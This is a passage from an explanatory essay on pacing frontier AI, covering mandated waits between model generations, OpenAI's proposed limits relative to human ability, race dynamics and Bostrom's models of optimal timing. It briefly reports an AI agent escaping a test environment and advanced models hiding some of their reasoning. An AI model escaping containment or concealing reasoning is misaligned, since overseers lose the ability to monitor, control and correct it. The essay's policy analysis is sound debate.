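- they would have to accept testing and audits
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without people
- governments and industry would control the overall pace of progress

The speed limit is a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted an experimental wait of 14 days.

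If a company needs three months to train each model, and each model is twice as able as the last, ability could grow sixteenfold in a year. Having to wait before starting on each new model would slow that growth.

| Wait | Models a year | Growth in ability over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 times |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 5 times |
| 90 days | 2 | 4 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models could keep working during the wait. But a fixed wait would also rule out Yudkowsky's series of ever-faster doublings. If every new model had to wait 90 days, a company could complete at most four generations a year, however clever its AI became. Ability could still grow very quickly if each generation were much more capable than the last, but people would have 90 days to examine each model before it started work on its successor.

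Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it pursues the goals its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

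Critics doubt that Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has less to fear from a rule that gives everyone fewer chances to overtake. Anthropic's lead doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it is a good reason to let somebody else write and enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that this strategy also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence, and that Anthropic's practices are not nearly good enough to justify it.

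### A limit that rises with people

On November 30, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which addresses how fast AI may advance and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

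Altman explained the purpose on a podcast released on December 6. He wants people to keep understanding AI, and said that "things that we can’t understand may also be harder for us to control", as Newsweek's Sanders reports. He was not confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance, would go well for people. He said limiting it seemed more important than giving everyone access to new models before companies use them for automated research. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he came to this view with regret because he considers himself a natural accelerationist.

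To stay short of the threshold, Altman's limit would let AI be smarter than people and make discoveries for them only as long as people could still follow. If the limit worked, human affairs would continue in roughly their present form, and the threshold would move further away whenever people became more capable.

How quickly a limit on AI tied to human ability would rise depends on what counts as human ability. If only unaided brains count, the limit would hardly rise for decades, because enhanced children take so long to grow up. If people's ability includes what they can do with AI tools, the limit could rise almost at once. A better AI would make its users more able, which would justify a still better AI, and the limit would no longer restrain anything. People might also get more done with such tools while understanding less of how they did it, so a limit meant to preserve understanding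 would have to measure understanding rather than what people get done.

OpenAI suggests measuring AI's progress by perplexity instead. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that Pachocki published, and he wants developers to use it as a shared basis for safety standards. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely next pieces of text. Perplexity is easy to compute but has no natural human equivalent, so it can't by itself show how far a model exceeds people. It also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

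According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman do want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the purpose. But if the most advanced models already hide some of their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, we may be very close to the first limit or already past it. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify a level for this limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty.

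### Whether someone else gets there first

In 1993, Vinge thought that all such restrictions would fail. He argued that better automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Recent events partly support him. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over the company's safety restrictions. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Executives now say they can't slow the race alone, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

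Vinge's argument is strongest when the winner of a race can use what it wins. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or to stop. Each assigns a value of 60 to both stopping, 100 to winning the race and 20 to losing it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 60 on average. Now suppose that any race has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, which is worth 0.

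| A country's choice | Safe race, rival stops | Safe race, rival races | Deadly race, rival stops | Deadly race, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

When the race is safe, racing is better whatever the rival does, and Vinge is right. When it is deadly, which with these numbers means a risk above 40 percent, each country does best by stopping if the other stops and racing if the other races. An agreement to stop could then last if each side believed the danger was real and could check that the other had stopped. A country that thought the risk was 10 percent would still want to cheat.

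Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that, for this reason, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to hold China back, and thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

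A restriction can gain time even if only one side obeys it. If the nearest rival is three months behind and progressing no faster, a company that stops for six weeks can resume while still in the lead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin quotes it. Vinge's claim is too strong for short delays. It is much harder to rebut in the case of the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want, which would have to hold even as better algorithms made superintelligence cheaper to build and easier to hide.

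### People who die during the delay

A delay could be safe for humanity and still exclude many people now alive, who would die before it ended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which he first called for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case against waiting too long. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging.

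His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

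Few people would accept a risk close to 97 percent. At a risk of 96 percent, a launch would give an average of 56 more years, compared with 40 without it, but nearly everyone would get none. Most people value their next few decades much more than a few extra decades a thousand years from now. Bostrom's later models account for this preference and for the option of waiting while safety improves.

In the simplest case of waiting, one woman has a 1 percent chance of dying in the next year, and will live for centuries if she survives until a successful launch. If launching now has a 5 percent chance of killing her, her chance of surviving is 95 percent. If she waits a year, she has a 99 percent chance of being alive at the launch, so waiting improves her odds only if the launch risk has fallen below about 4 percent. For small risks, each year of delay has to cut the launch risk by about one percentage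 point to be worth it to her.

The required fall depends heavily on who is waiting. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of being fatal today, it is:

| Chance of dying in the next year | Fall in launch risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | 0.06 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 8.9 points |
| 30% | No fall is large enough |

A gravely ill person in the last row is more likely to die during a year's wait than from an immediate launch, so she should want the launch now, even if waiting would make it perfectly safe.

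The best delay also depends on how quickly safety improves. A simplified version of Bostrom's model gives these results for the woman with a 1 percent yearly risk, if a launch today carries a 20 percent risk.

| Share of the remaining danger removed each year | Best delay | Her chance of surviving to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 80% |
| 5% | 3.9 years | 80.4% |
| 10% | 7.9 years | 84% |
| 20% | 6.9 years | 89% |
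| 50% | 3.8 years | 95% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 98% |

Waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years, though in his model it is best never to launch if the danger is extreme and no research reduces it. He favors moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's waiting period resembles that pause, but comes after every model instead of once. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

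By this reckoning, the delays that companies have adopted so far would need to reduce the danger only slightly to be worthwhile. If Anthropic's six-week delay postponed a cure for everything by six weeks, about 7 million people would die in the meantime. A 0.09 percent risk of killing all 8.3 billion people would cause as many deaths on average, so the delay would be worth it for people now alive if it reduced that risk by more than 0.09 percentage points. The delay probably causes fewer than 7 million deaths, because other companies kept working and superintelligence could not prevent every death.

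### Future people and consent

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He had planned to analyze those of future generations too but left this out for length. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cautions that the best date overall also depends on other factors.

Counting future people can change whether a delay is justified. At the present rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and their lives count equally, a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay.

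| Future people whom extinction would prevent | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None counted | 0.75 percentage points |
| 100 billion | 0.06 points |
| 10 trillion | 0.0006 points |

With 10 trillion future people, even waiting until everyone now alive had died would be right if it cut the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Humanity would then have a better chance of joining the singularity, but everyone alive today would miss it. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be right from this point of view, and showed this in 2003.

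People who count only existing lives can reply that delay harms patients who die waiting for a cure, while someone who is never born loses nothing. Waiting also has dangers for future people. If war or an engineered disease has a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay helps them only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the risk for herself, but whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and of gambling, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who doesn't want to live for centuries, or who would never receive the cure, would bear the risk and gain little.

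People who die during a delay have not consented to it either. But most people think that exposing a healthy person to a new danger needs a much better justification than failing to rescue someone from a disease. A doctor may not perform a risky operation on a man who has refused it, even if it would probably lengthen his life and provide knowledge that would save five other patients.

No launch date could satisfy everyone. If the danger of launching is 20 percent today and falls by one point a year, a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait, but a woman with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should not. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because they include people with little time left. A worldwide vote might favor a later one, since half of humanity is younger than about 30 and has a low risk of dying soon, though many of those voters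 would also consider their parents.
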